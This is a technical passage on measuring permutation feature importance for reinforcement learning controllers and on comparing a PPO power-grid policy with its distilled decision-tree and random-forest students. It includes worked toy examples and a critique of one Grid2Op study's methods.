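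According to scikit-learn's documentation, rankings can depend heavily on the chosen score when some classes are much rarer than others, as they are for a controller that nearly always holds. One remedy is to compute the score separately for each reference action. Shuffling the alarm changes 98 per cent of the "switch" decisions but only 2 per cent of the "hold" decisions. These separate figures show the policy's reliance on the alarm far better than the overall 3.9 per cent.

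### Changes in the probabilities

Action agreement also ignores any disturbance too small to change the most probable action. A score based on probabilities picks this up. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy's action probabilities before and after the shuffle, averaged over the states. For one state with original observation $o$ and shuffled observation $\tilde{o}$ it is

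$$D = \sum_a \pi(a \mid o)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid \tilde{o})}$$

In the earlier example, where the probability of switching falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226$.

A closely related score is the drop in *log-likelihood*, the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to a recorded action. If the recorded action was "switch", the drop in this state is $\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.6 = 0.405$. If it was "hold", the log-likelihood rises by 1.386, because holding has become more probable. When the recorded actions are sampled from the policy itself, "switch" occurs nine times in ten and the average drop is again 0.226. The two scores therefore agree on average for sampled actions, but not if the record contains only the most probable ones.

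Suppose a PPO network implements the ten-state rule by switching with probability 0.9 when both observations favour it, 0.6 when only one does and 0.1 when neither does. The average divergence is then 0.21 for either observation. For the bus, 29 per cent of this comes from the five states with high loading. In those states, shuffling the bus never changes the most probable action, so they matter only if the controller samples its actions.

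Probability scores are hard to use with trees. In both ten-state trees, every leaf assigns probability 1 to a single action, so any shuffle that changes the action gives the original action a probability of zero and makes the divergence infinite. An analyst can impose a minimum probability, but the score then depends on the minimum chosen. Each observation scores 1.15 with a minimum of 0.01 and 2.30 with a minimum of 0.0001. The network chooses the same actions as the trees, but its score is 0.21.

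### Loss of return

Neither the changed actions nor the changed probabilities show whether the change does any harm. If switching and holding were equally good whenever the loading is low, shuffling the bus would alter a quarter of the controller's actions at no cost. To measure the cost, the analyst has to let the disturbed policy run the system:

$$I_j^{\text{return}} = \bar{G} - \bar{G}_j$$

Here $\bar{G}$ is the average return of the intact policy and $\bar{G}_j$ its average return when feature $j$ is scrambled at every step.

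The analyst can't shuffle values during a run because the later states don't exist yet, but can draw a replacement value at each step from a record of earlier runs. The policy receives the false value while the simulator keeps the true one, so an overloaded line still trips on time even if the policy's reading of it is low. Drawing a new value at every step makes a slowly changing reading jump, and a bus assignment that normally stays the same for hours could change every few minutes. Giving the policy the whole sequence of readings from a different run avoids this.

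In the alarm example, suppose that the policy earns a reward of 1 for each step it reaches, a needless switch is harmless and a missed alarm ends the run. The alarm is equally likely to sound at any of the 50 steps. With the correct alarm readings, the policy always earns 50. When the readings are random, it misses the real alarm 98 per cent of the time and its average return falls to about 26, so a feature that accounts for 3.9 per cent of the actions accounts for almost half of the return.

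Kim and Ha (2020), in *Observation Space Matters*, used a test of this kind to decide which measurements simulated robots need. They first trained an additional policy with *dropout* on its inputs, which blanks out random inputs during training to keep the policy from becoming too sensitive to any one of them. They then ran this policy, replacing one observation at a time with random values from its range, and measured the change in score as a fraction of the original score. Observations whose replacement made little difference were candidates for removal.

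This test differs from permutation importance in two ways. First, it draws random values from a feature's range, and these may not follow the feature's usual distribution. If a grid element is on busbar 2 in 1 per cent of states, shuffling keeps that share, but drawing the two possible values with equal probability raises it to 50 per cent and exaggerates the feature's importance. Second, the scores describe the policy trained with dropout, which may rely on its inputs differently from the policy that will control the robot. Dividing by the original score is also a problem in control, where returns can be zero or negative.

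Scrambling an observation can even raise the return, which the share of changed actions cannot show. Kim and Ha treat such an observation as unnecessary or "malicious". For instance, a grid controller that had learned to overreact to one generator's output might do better if that reading were random.

The main drawbacks of the return score are that it is slow to compute and noisy. In the power-grid study by Dmitruka and Freivalds, running the PPO policy through 100 validation episodes took 1,222 seconds. At that rate, ten repeats for a single feature would take about 3.4 hours, whereas scoring on recorded states needs no simulation. The reward per episode averaged 4,530 with a standard deviation of 2,490, so the average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 249, or 5.5 per cent. If the policy ran with and without the permutation on separate sets of episodes, a 3 per cent drop in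 return would be hard to tell from chance. Using the same episodes for both, with the same demand and generation, should cancel part of the noise.

### Behaviour, predicted value and performance

Another example from Beechey and colleagues illustrates numerically the distinction between behaviour, predicted value and performance. In a small grid, moving north is always best. Each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, so the return is 9 from the two squares next to the goal and 8 from the two squares behind them. The agent observes its column and row.

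The row's permutation importance depends on what the analyst measures. Shuffling the row's values across the four squares changes the value function's prediction by 1 in half of the states on average, so the mean change is 0.5. The shuffling doesn't change the policy's actions or reduce its return, because the policy always moves north.

A feature's contributions to behaviour and to performance can also differ in less artificial policies. In one square of another of their grids, the column contributes more than the row to the probability of the best action, yet both contribute equally to performance because the column also makes the worst action more likely. A log-likelihood score misses such effects too, since it measures how much probability the original action loses but not which actions gain it. This matters greatly to a power grid operator, because the lost probability could go to an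 equally useful switch or to one that overloads a neighbouring line.

Their own method for measuring performance, SVERL-P, hides features rather than shuffling them. When the agent cannot see a feature, its action probabilities become an average over the states that match what it can still see, weighted by how often the policy visits them. The researchers evaluate the return of the resulting policy for every combination of visible features, then use Shapley values to divide the total among the features. The *local* version hides features in only one state, while the *global* version hides them in every state. In a third grid, the global version attributed 1.43 units of return to the column and 0.64 to the row.

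This method gives a fuller explanation than shuffling one feature at a time, and it avoids the combinations of readings that never occur together but that shuffling can create when features are correlated. However, it requires knowing which states match each partial observation, and the number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature. Beechey and colleagues computed exact values only in small environments, the largest of which had about 175,000 states. Scrambling one feature during a run is much cruder but is still feasible for a policy with a hundred inputs.

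Dmitruka and Freivalds use permutation importance to compare PPO, the tree and the forest, but they don't specify in the main text which score they measured. Their rankings could therefore reflect how much shuffling a feature changed the policy's actions or how much it reduced the reward.

### An implementation in RLlib

RLlib, an open-source library for reinforcement learning, includes a *feature importance* module that estimates permutation importance. In an earlier version of the code, the module takes a batch of recorded observations and computes the policy's actions with random exploration turned off. It then shuffles one column of the observations at a time, computes the actions again and compares them with the originals, without running a simulation. The module belongs to RLlib's *off-policy estimators*, which are tools for evaluating policies from recorded data, but it does not estimate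 return, and its discount factor setting is an unused placeholder.

The code averages the absolute difference between the old and new actions. This suits continuous actions such as a motor's torque, but for discrete actions the code subtracts one action's number from another's. In the ten-state example, hold is 0 and switch is 1, so the average difference still equals the share of changed actions. The PPO teacher in the power-grid study, however, had 219 actions, whose numbering has no physical meaning, and chose 147 and 67 most often. A change from 147 to 67 would count as 80, and a change from 147 to 148 as 1. A feature that caused the first change in only 2 per cent of states would score 1.6 and outrank a feature that caused the second change in every state. The code can avoid this by checking only whether the two actions differ.

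By default, the module shuffles each feature only once, and it returns the average over repeats without their spread. A user who keeps the default therefore cannot tell whether a difference in importance between two features is real or due to chance in the shuffling.

Captum's *Feature Permutation* is a similar tool for neural networks in general. Its documentation defines a feature's score as the error before shuffling minus the error after, so a feature that the network relies on gets a negative score, the opposite of scikit-learn's convention. Both tools shuffle values within the batch of states they receive. If the batch is a short stretch of a single run, a line may stay on the same busbar throughout. Shuffling its bus assignment then changes nothing, and the feature scores zero however much the policy relies on it. Drawing each batch from many runs prevents this.

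## What must be held fixed before PPO, tree and forest can be compared?

Permutation importance is computed the same way for a network and a tree, so some researchers recommend it for comparing models. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), a survey with an application to insurance, lists comparability between models as one of the method's advantages. *Interpretation of machine learning predictions for patient outcomes in electronic health records* (2019) claims that it allows "apples-to-apples comparisons" of models trained on the same data. But the user must choose several settings, and identical policies can get different scores if those settings differ.

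The shuffles are the easiest setting to share. If an analyst uses a separate single shuffle of the bus for each of the two ten-state trees, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.15. Using the same shuffle for both trees reduces that standard deviation to zero.

The comparison must also use the same score for all three models. In an example from scikit-learn's documentation, the most important feature of a regression model for diabetes data has an importance of 0.204, 0.081 or 1,014, depending on the score. The order of the features stays roughly the same, but one feature's importance is clearly above zero under two of the scores and not under the third.

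### The reference action

Suppose a student of the ten-state teacher stops growing after one test and switches only when the bus is 2. It agrees with the teacher in nine of the ten states and wrongly holds in the state with bus 1 and high loading. Shuffling gives each state the opposite bus with probability one half, and the student's action reverses whenever the bus changes. The bus's importance then depends on whether the reference action is the teacher's or the student's own before shuffling.

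| Policy | Reference action | Agreement before | Agreement after | Importance of the bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Its own | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Student | The teacher's | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Teacher | Its own, which is also the teacher's | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The student's two scores differ because of the one state it gets wrong. Shuffling gives that state bus 2 half of the time, and the student then switches, as the teacher does, which adds 0.5 agreements on average. The student loses an average of 4.5 agreements across the other nine states, so the net loss is 4 out of 10. A student that had learned the rule backwards, switching only on bus 1, would score 0.5 against its own actions but −0.4 against the teacher's, because shuffling would make it agree with the teacher more often.

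The teacher's score is the same either way because the teacher predicts its own actions perfectly. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for numerical outputs. If a model predicts perfectly and the loss is squared error, a feature's importance equals the average squared change in the model's output.

The teacher's actions are an even less complete reference when there are more than two actions, because shuffling a feature can move a student from one wrong action to another without changing its agreement with the teacher. In the power-grid study, the tree matched PPO's most probable action in 78.3 per cent of test states, so such changes could go uncounted in about a fifth of the states.

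A policy's own actions are the right reference for measuring how much its behaviour depends on a feature. Fisher and colleagues cite work from 2016 that measures changes in predictions in this way, whether or not they affect the loss. Measuring how much a student's imitation depends on the feature requires the teacher's actions instead. Using the teacher's actions for all three policies therefore compares a change in behaviour for PPO with a loss of imitation for the tree and the forest.

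### Unequal baselines and dominant actions

A policy that agrees with the reference in few states has little agreement to lose. We can estimate how much by shuffling whole observations, so that each state receives all the readings of another state. The policy's action then has no connection with the state, and the remaining agreement is what chance would produce:

$$c = \sum_a p_a q_a$$

$p_a$ is the share of states with reference action $a$, and $q_a$ is the share in which the policy chooses $a$. For the student, with the teacher's actions as the reference, $c = 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, so its agreement can fall by 0.4. For the teacher, $c = 0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, so its agreement can fall by 0.48.

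Dividing each score by the available fall makes the policies more comparable. Shuffling the bus accounts for all of the student's available fall, whichever reference the analyst uses, and for 52 per cent of the teacher's. A score can still exceed the available fall, because shuffling one feature can create combinations of readings that shuffling whole observations cannot.

When the reference is the policy's own action, the available fall is $1 - \sum_a p_a^2$, the Gini impurity of the policy's actions. It is 0.5 for a policy that divides its states evenly between two actions, but 0.039 for the policy that switches at one alarm in 50 steps. In the tree from the power-grid study, a single leaf assigns the same action to 89.6 per cent of the samples, so shuffling whole observations across the samples would change at most about 20 per cent of the tree's actions. A feature that completely determines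 the action can score 0.5 in one policy and less than 0.2 in another because the second policy repeats one action more often.

Dominant actions also make it harder to tell useful features from useless ones. In *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests*, Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix (2013) simulated data with 15 informative and 50 uninformative features, and reduced the share of the rarer class from 50 to 1 per cent. As the classes became more unequal, permutation importance based on the error rate lost its ability to separate informative features from uninformative ones. When the rarer class makes up only 5 per cent of the data, they note, a forest may assign every example to the common class, and shuffling a feature cannot change the predictions of such a forest.

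Their alternative replaces the error rate with the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen example of one class receives a higher predicted probability of belonging to that class than a randomly chosen example of the other. The AUC gives both classes equal weight and reflects changes in a tree's probabilities that are too small to change its predicted class. It separated the features better than the error rate did when the classes were unequal, and about equally well when they were balanced.

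For policies with many actions, a simpler remedy is to compute the share of changed actions separately for each reference action and then average the shares. In the alarm example this average is 50 per cent, and it would still be 50 per cent if the alarm were ten times rarer. But an action that occurs in only two or three states counts as much as one that occurs in thousands, so the average can be noisy.

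### Sampled or most probable actions

A student tree with one action per leaf always gives the same action for the same observation, but a PPO policy may sample its actions. Dmitruka and Freivalds report that the power-grid teacher ended training with a policy entropy of about 1.40. An even choice among four actions has almost the same entropy, so this policy will often choose different actions for the same observation.

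The effect on the scores can be large. The earlier PPO network implements the ten-state rule with switching probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. If the analyst samples its action twice in each state without shuffling anything, the two actions agree only 76 per cent of the time. The bus's importance therefore depends on how the analyst handles this randomness.

| Treatment of the network's actions | Importance of the bus |
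|---|---|
| Most probable action before and after shuffling | 0.25 |
| New samples before and after, minus the agreement of 0.76 expected without shuffling | 0.13 |
| New samples before and after, with perfect agreement assumed as the baseline | 0.37 |
| Samples that use the same random number before and after | 0.20 |

The student that switches only on bus 2 scores 0.5 by all four methods, so it would appear to rely on the bus between 1.4 and nearly four times as much as the network does, depending on the method. The value of 0.37 is an error, because it counts ordinary sampling variation as an effect of the bus. The other three methods are defensible, but the analyst must use the same one for every policy. Using the most probable action treats PPO and the trees alike, but if the deployed controller samples its actions, the score describes a slightly different controller.

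### Differences, ratios and shares

Which policy seems to rely more on a feature can depend on whether importance is computed as the difference or the ratio between the errors before and after shuffling. Measured against the teacher's actions, shuffling the bus feature raises the student's error from 0.1 to 0.5 and the teacher's from 0 to 0.25. The student seems to rely more on the bus by the difference (0.4 against 0.25), but the ratio reverses the order because it is 5 for the student and infinite for the teacher.

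SLDS LMU's *Introduction to Feature Importance*, a chapter of an online book, suggests that the ratio can be preferable for comparing models. This makes sense when the models predict the same outcome with different but substantial errors. It does not work for comparing a teacher with its students, because the teacher's original loss is zero. The statistical bounds that Fisher and colleagues derived for the ratio exclude this case.

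Another option is to report each feature's share of the total importance, which gives the bus 100 per cent for the student and 50 per cent for the teacher. Shares remove differences in overall scale, which is useful when one policy's scores are all lower because of a dominant action. But they hide real differences in sensitivity. Two observations would each have a 50 per cent share even if shuffling either one changed only one action in a thousand.

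The teacher's two scores add up to 0.50, but shuffling both observations together changes only 48 per cent of its actions, so the total doesn't measure their combined effect. Adding a near-copy of a feature to the observation vector can also change every feature's share of the total, so shares are comparable only when the policies receive the same list of features.

### Whose states?

Even when policies are compared on a shared data set, its states usually come from one policy's runs. *ReShap* (2026), a method for distilling reinforcement learning policies into interpretable ones, builds its training data from the states that the original policy visits, so each kind of state is as common in the data as it is for that policy. Those frequencies can differ once the distilled policy is in control, because its own actions then determine which states follow.

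The toy student shows how different those states can be. It moves the line to bus 1 and then leaves it there, even if the loading is high. Ten states recorded while it is in control might therefore consist of seven with bus 1 and low loading, two with bus 1 and high loading, and one with bus 2 and high loading. The scores below use each policy's own actions as the reference.

| Policy and observation | Original ten states | States from the student's service |
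|---|---|---|
| Teacher, bus | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Teacher, loading | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Student, bus | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Student, loading | 0 | 0 |

Neither policy has changed, but the teacher's importance score for loading is now five times its score for the bus. If the analyst scored the teacher on the original states and the student on its own states, the teacher would appear to rely more on the bus than the student does (0.25 against 0.18).

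No single data set reproduces the conditions in which both policies normally operate. Beechey and colleagues weight states by how often the policy being explained visits them in the long run, which suits an explanation of one policy. Comparing two policies this way mixes differences between the policies with differences between the states they visit. Using a shared data set separates these differences, but at least one policy is then tested in conditions it would not normally meet.

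Where a simulator is available, the best solution is to record states from every policy and score every policy on each record. In the example, the student relies more on the bus than the teacher does on both records, so this finding doesn't depend on which policy's states the analyst uses. The teacher's equal reliance on bus and loading holds only on the original record.

An average over a policy's own states must also ignore the direction of each effect. In their later framework, Beechey and colleagues prove that, for every policy and every feature, the feature's signed Shapley contributions to the probability of an action average to zero over the states the policy visits in the long run. Comparing such averages would therefore reveal nothing. The share of changed actions does not have this problem because it counts changes towards switching and changes towards holding alike.

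### Selecting states by the value of a feature

The recorded values also determine how much shuffling disturbs a feature, because shuffling can only replace a reading with another from the same data set. The same issue is easier to see in methods that change a feature by a chosen amount. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that importance scores from different perturbation sizes "cannot be meaningfully compared", and suggests dividing all scores by the highest one to bring them closer together. This would not correct a data set in which the analyst has narrowed the range of only one feature.

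In the ten-state example, the teacher's importance scores depend on which states the analyst keeps, even though its rule stays the same. Keeping only the five states with low loading leaves a single loading value to shuffle, so the loading's importance falls from 0.25 to 0, while the bus's importance rises from 0.25 to 0.32. If the analyst keeps only the five states with high loading, both observations score 0 because the teacher always switches.

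Selection can also reverse a comparison between two policies. Suppose a line's loading is spread evenly between 0 and 1. One policy switches above 0.9 and the other above 0.5. Over all states, shuffling the loading changes 18 per cent of the first policy's actions and 50 per cent of the second's. If the analyst keeps only loadings above 0.85, the first policy's score rises to 44 per cent, because its threshold lies within the selected range. The second policy's score falls to 0, because it switches in every remaining state.

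When a numerical output depends linearly on independent features, narrowing a feature's range always lowers its importance. In the reference values that Borgonovo and colleagues calculate for such a model with squared error, a feature's importance is twice its squared weight times its variance. Keeping only the top 15 per cent of an evenly spread feature's range would therefore cut its importance by almost 98 per cent.

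Analysts of grid controllers have good reason to select stressed states, because decisions matter most in them. Dmitruka and Freivalds collected data for their student models only from states in which at least one line was loaded above 85 per cent of its limit. This rule restricts the range of the highest loading in each state, but the loading of any single line may still vary widely. The rule's effect on a line's importance therefore depends on how often that line is the most heavily loaded.

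### Are scores from different models comparable at all?

Some researchers reject these comparisons altogether. Kaiser, Klein and Kaack (2024) used grouped permutation importance in *From Counting Stations to City-Wide Estimates* to find which data sources best predict bicycle traffic in Berlin. They state that the scores are "not comparable across models but only within each model", but give no argument for this.

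Importance scores in their study are hard to compare across models for two reasons. First, the average percentage error for daily traffic was 41 for the best model, a set of boosted trees, and 128 for linear regression, so a rise of ten points would be a large loss for the boosted trees and a small one for linear regression. Second, the researchers selected features separately for each model, so a group such as infrastructure could contain different measurements in different models. A difference in the group's scores would then partly reflect which features were selected.

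These problems come from the settings, not from permutation importance itself. Borgonovo and colleagues trained a linear model, a neural network and a random forest on the same simulated data, with ten features of known importance. When the features were independent, the estimated scores matched the true values for all three models, although the forest predicted less accurately than the other two. When two features were strongly correlated, the forest's scores for them differed from the other models' scores because the models extrapolate differently. Importance scores can therefore be comparable across models, but using the same settings doesn't guarantee it.

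For PPO, a tree and a forest, three kinds of comparison remain possible:

- **Absolute drops** are comparable when each policy's own action is the reference and the states, shuffles and treatment of randomness are the same. Every baseline is then 1, and a score of 0.5 against 0.25 means that shuffling changed twice as many actions. Action frequencies still affect these scores, so the analyst should report the available fall for each policy. Drops measured against the teacher compare only losses of imitation.
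- **Shares** can also be compared when one policy's scores are all lower by the same factor, provided that the policies receive the same features. They show how a policy's sensitivity is divided, not how large it is.
- **Ranks** do not change under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores, so they can be compared even when the baselines differ. They can still change with the states, as the teacher's did, and small differences may reverse by chance.

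These comparisons all concern particular trained policies. For comparing PPO with tree learning in general, Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021) propose a version of permutation importance that averages over repeated training runs, with confidence intervals that account for the variation between the resulting models.

Students that imitate the teacher equally well can rely on a feature to very different degrees. Fisher and colleagues call the range of a feature's importance across all sufficiently accurate models of a given kind its *model class reliance*. Only three deterministic policies using these two observations agree with the toy teacher in at least nine of the ten states: the teacher's own rule, switching only on bus 2, and switching only on high loading. Measured against each policy's own actions, the bus's importance is 0.25, 0.5 and 0 respectively. One student scoring higher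 than the teacher on the bus is therefore not evidence that distillation generally increases reliance on it, because another student with the same agreement might not use the bus at all.

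## What did a study of power-grid control find when it used both measures?

Dmitruka and Freivalds trained a PPO network to control a small simulated power grid, then distilled it into a decision tree and a random forest. They used Gini importance for the tree and permutation importance to compare all three policies. The tree and the forest kept the grid running longer than the PPO network. Line loadings ranked highest for the network, while bus assignments ranked highest for the tree and the forest. Dmitruka and Freivalds call this difference a "representational shift".

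### The grid and its observations

The simulator, Grid2Op, is an open-source Python package from the French grid operator RTE. The study used its 14-bus environment, which has 14 substations, 20 power lines, 6 generators and 11 loads (points where consumers draw power). Each substation has two busbars, and the controller can split a substation by connecting some of its elements to one busbar and the rest to the other, which changes how current flows through the whole network. Such switching costs almost nothing, whereas changing generator output is expensive, as van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A line that stays above its thermal limit for too long disconnects, and its current moves to other lines, which may then overload. A run fails when a load or generator loses its connection to the grid.

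The controllers received nine observation types: line loadings, the power of each generator, the power of each load, the topology vector, whether each line is connected, how long each line has been overloaded, the waiting time before the controller may act on a line again, the same waiting time for substations, and *actual dispatch*. The *Observation* page of the documentation for Grid2Op, the simulator, defines actual dispatch as the change in generator output that the simulator is currently making at the controller's request. All 219 actions in the study concern the topology, so this reading should always be zero. Shuffling it should then have no effect on any policy, and a nonzero permutation score would point to an error in the calculation.

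Most of the grid controllers that van der Sar and colleagues review also receive line loadings and the topology vector. Their designers mostly chose the observations using domain knowledge and intuition, and none selected features systematically. Designers could therefore learn something they had not tested from an importance ranking.

### A partly trained teacher

The teacher was a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Dmitruka and Freivalds trained it for 200,000 steps, rewarding safe operation, spare line capacity and long survival, and penalizing overloads, illegal actions and system failure. They skipped calm periods to concentrate training on stressed states.

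At the end of training, the policy was still far from deterministic. Its entropy had fallen from 5.35, close to the 5.39 of a uniform choice among 219 actions, to 1.40. The value function explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in returns. The researchers describe the teacher as useful but not necessarily fully optimised.

### Two students with contradictory labels

The researchers set the loading threshold for the students' training data at 85 per cent, just below the 90 per cent region where the controller actively intervenes, so that the students would also see states where trouble was approaching. In each state, the researchers drew three actions from the teacher's probabilities, so the same observation could appear with up to three different labels.

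The decision tree could have at most 100 leaves, and it reached that limit with a depth of 18. The forest's 100 trees had no such limit and averaged 954 leaves each, with 190,628 nodes in total.

| Student | Matches the teacher's most probable action | Action is among the teacher's three most probable |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 99.9% |
| Random forest | 63.3% | 93.8% |

The forest could represent more complicated rules, yet it copied the teacher less well. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that it smoothed over the contradictory labels, whereas the small tree predicted the most common actions. Overfitting could also explain the result, since a tree with 954 leaves can memorise more of the individual actions sampled from the teacher's probabilities. Training students on the teacher's most probable actions would show how much the sampled labels matter, and the researchers recommend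 comparing different kinds of labels in future work.

The main text does not describe the split between training and test states. Each state has three entries, and states are only five minutes apart, so a random split would put copies or near-copies of training states in the test set. The agreement figures would then be higher than on new runs.

Although the teacher had 219 actions, a student mainly had to learn when to apply a few recurring switches. The teacher used 149 of the actions in the stressed states, but it chose action 147, which reconfigures substation 8, about 2,700 times and action 67, which reconfigures substation 3, about 1,540 times. Van der Sar and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an agent from 2021, which controlled a modified version of the 14-bus grid by switching only at substations 1, 3 and 8.

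### The students outperformed the teacher

Dmitruka and Freivalds then tested each policy on 100 episodes that they had held back from training. Each episode lasted at most 6,048 five-minute steps, or three weeks. Their baseline was an agent that never acts.

| Policy | Mean reward | Median reward | Mean steps survived | Episodes reaching one week | Episodes reaching three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
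| No action | 1,821 | 1,238 | 1,584 | 26 | 3 |
| PPO | 4,530 | 5,322 | 3,884 | 72 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 5,584 | 7,110 | 4,728 | 85 | 59 |
| Random forest | 5,581 | 7,110 | 4,728 | 85 | 59 |

The tree's mean reward was 1,054 higher than PPO's, a difference of 23 per cent. This is about three standard errors, even ignoring that both policies probably faced the same episodes, so the choice of episodes is unlikely to explain it. But the study describes only one teacher, and a better one might have left its students less room to improve. The agent from 2021 completed 96.5 per cent of its one-week scenarios, although on a different version of the grid.

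The researchers offer three explanations for the students' advantage. The teacher's policy was stochastic and could choose a poor action when several had similar probabilities, whereas the students were deterministic. The training data left out calm states, so the students used their capacity for decisions that mattered. Trees also handle discrete topology variables naturally, and these variables may be a simpler and more effective basis for switching than line loadings.

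Only the third explanation depends on the importance results, and the main text reports no experiment that tests it separately from the other two. Always taking the PPO network's most probable action would show how much of the gain came from removing randomness, and training a second tree without the topology vector would show how much came from the bus assignments.

The two students survived almost the same number of steps in total, 472,802 and 472,804. But their rates of agreement with the teacher differed by 15 percentage points, so they must have chosen different actions in at least 15 per cent of the test states. Agreement with the teacher therefore predicted closed-loop return poorly in this study.

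The reported times do not establish the abstract's further claim that the students need a fraction of the teacher's computation for inference. Dividing total time by total steps gives about 3.1 milliseconds per step for PPO, 3.0 for the tree and 3.2 for the forest. The agent that never acts took 3.8, so the simulation must account for most of the time.

The students were not always safe either. In one episode that both completed, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120 per cent of its limit. In another, all four policies failed at around the same time. The researchers take this as a sign that some situations need other actions or longer planning.

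### What Gini importance showed for the tree

The decision tree first tests the bus assignment of an element that Dmitruka and Freivalds call element 8. The next few tests also mostly check the topology, and thresholds on quantities such as consumers' demand appear only further down. Topology variables also make up 14 of the tree's 20 most important features in the Gini ranking, and only two of the 20 are line loadings.

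Gini importance is biased towards features with many cut points, but that bias would favour line loadings over bus assignments, so it does not readily explain this result. Topology variables had more chances to enter the top 20, however, because the grid has 57 bus assignments and 20 line loadings, according to a Grid2Op tutorial that uses the same grid (*02 Observation.ipynb*).

The apparent leaf that predicts action 147 and covers 89.6 per cent of the samples is probably a node that divides further. The drawing shows only the top three levels of a tree with depth 18. Action 147 makes up at most about 62 per cent of the recorded actions, so many samples at this node must have other labels, and further tests could help to separate them. If the node does divide, the tree's actions may vary more than the drawing suggests, and the limit of about 20 per cent on how many of them could change when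 whole observations are shuffled would no longer hold.

### What permutation importance showed for all three

The researchers used permutation importance to compare all three policies "on a common basis". They plotted the five highest-ranked features of each policy and the importance of each observation type.

| Policy | Highest-ranked feature | Highest-ranked observation type |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Loading of line 11 | Line loading |
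| Decision tree | Bus assignment of element 8 | Topology |
| Random forest | Bus assignment of element 8 | Topology |

The teacher's top feature, the loading of line 11, is plausibly connected to action 147, the action it chooses most often. In Grid2Op's numbering, line 11 starts at substation 8, which action 147 reconfigures. The study does not specify its numbering, but if it is the same, the teacher may use the line's loading to decide whether to reconfigure that substation.

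Element 8 is harder to place because elements and substations are numbered separately, so it may not belong to substation 8. If 8 is its position in the simulator's topology vector, which lists the elements of one substation after another, it belongs to substation 1. Substation 0 has three elements and substation 1 has six, so substation 1 occupies positions 3 to 8.

Wherever the element is, its bus assignment partly reflects the controller's earlier actions. In the tutorial's example, every element starts on busbar 1, and in this study only the controller's switching would move one to busbar 2. The students' highest-ranked feature may therefore show whether the teacher had made a particular switch earlier in the run. That would help predict the teacher's next action, since repeating a completed switch has no effect.

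The tree's first test, its Gini ranking and its permutation ranking all point to topology. The first two come from the same fitting process, but permutation importance is computed from the finished tree's outputs, so it provides a separate check. PPO has only a permutation ranking, so the claim that teacher and students rely on different observation types depends entirely on how the researchers computed that ranking.

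### How the researchers interpret the difference

Dmitruka and Freivalds conclude that the students approximate the teacher's choices through a different representation of the grid, which they do not see as necessarily a flaw. Grid operators already think about switching in terms of which element is on which busbar, so they may find a tree that does the same easier to check than a controller explained by line loadings.

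However, rules based mainly on topology may work poorly when the same topology occurs under different electrical conditions. A tree that learned to switch whenever an element is on busbar 1 could do so even when the level of demand makes the switch harmful. The researchers call this trade-off between ease of auditing and generalisation the central one in their experiment. They did not test it directly, as they could have done by running the tree on familiar topologies with unusual patterns of demand.

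The researchers recommend the single tree over the forest, which was much larger and performed no better, but they treat the tree as a candidate controller, not a certified one. In service, it would need action filters, checks on what happens if a line fails, detection of unfamiliar states and a conservative fallback. They note that the results come from one small grid and 100 episodes, and that a different loading threshold for the training data could have changed the balance between early intervention and needless switching. Longer training or a network designed for graphs could also change the outcome.

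### Missing details of the permutation test

The main text does not specify which score the permutation rankings used, but loss of reward seems unlikely because it would have taken so long to measure. The nine observation types contain 174 features, and the three policies together took 69 minutes to run their 100 episodes. At that rate, repeating the episodes once for every feature would have taken about eight days. Shuffling features in recorded states would have been far quicker, but the main text does not confirm that the researchers did this.

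If the researchers did score actions, the reference action is also unknown. It could be each policy's own action, the teacher's most probable action, or the sampled action that served as a label for the students. An analyst who passes the students' test set to scikit-learn's permutation function would use the sampled labels. Even the teacher would not match these perfectly, because in a state where its most probable action has a probability of 0.6, that action matches only 60 per cent of the samples on average. It is also unclear from the main text whether the teacher sampled its actions during the permutation test.

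It is also unclear which states the researchers shuffled. The stressed states in the distillation data came from the teacher's runs, while the validation episodes would also contain calm states and, for the students, topologies produced by their own switching. A line loading or bus assignment that varies widely in one data set may hardly vary in the other.

The text also omits the number of shuffles and any measure of the variation between them. This matters most for the individual features, because a small lead for line 11 over another line could be due to chance. For the observation types, the text does not specify whether each type's score came from adding up the scores of its individual features or from shuffling them all together. The two methods can produce different rankings.

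The reported contrast could still be right despite these gaps. If the researchers used the same settings for all three policies, a change from line loadings to topology in both students is less likely to be due to chance than a small difference in one score would be. But another researcher could not reproduce the rankings from the main text's description.

The researchers warn that permutation importance should be interpreted cautiously when features are correlated. Line loadings and bus assignments are correlated because moving an element to another busbar changes the currents in the surrounding lines.

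## What goes wrong when the shuffled observations are correlated?

Line loadings and bus assignments contain overlapping information about the grid, which distorts permutation importance in two ways. Redundancy lowers a feature's score, because the policy can still get the same information from another feature. Shuffling also makes the policy extrapolate to combinations of readings that never occur, which often raises the score because the policy's output for them may have little to do with its normal decisions.

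### Redundant observations

Suppose a controller reads a line's busbar from three sensors that always agree, and switches if at least two of them show bus 2. Shuffling one sensor never changes the action, because the other two still form a majority. All three sensors therefore have a permutation importance of zero, although the controller uses nothing else. A second controller that reads only the first sensor would choose the same action in every recorded state, but that sensor would score 0.5 if each busbar appears in half of the states.

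In a linear model scored by squared error, a feature's permutation importance grows with the square of its weight, so the scores depend on how training divided the weight among copies of the feature. If half of a feature's weight is moved to an exact copy, the model's predictions for real examples stay the same, but each of the two features gets a quarter of the original score, and their scores add up to half of it.

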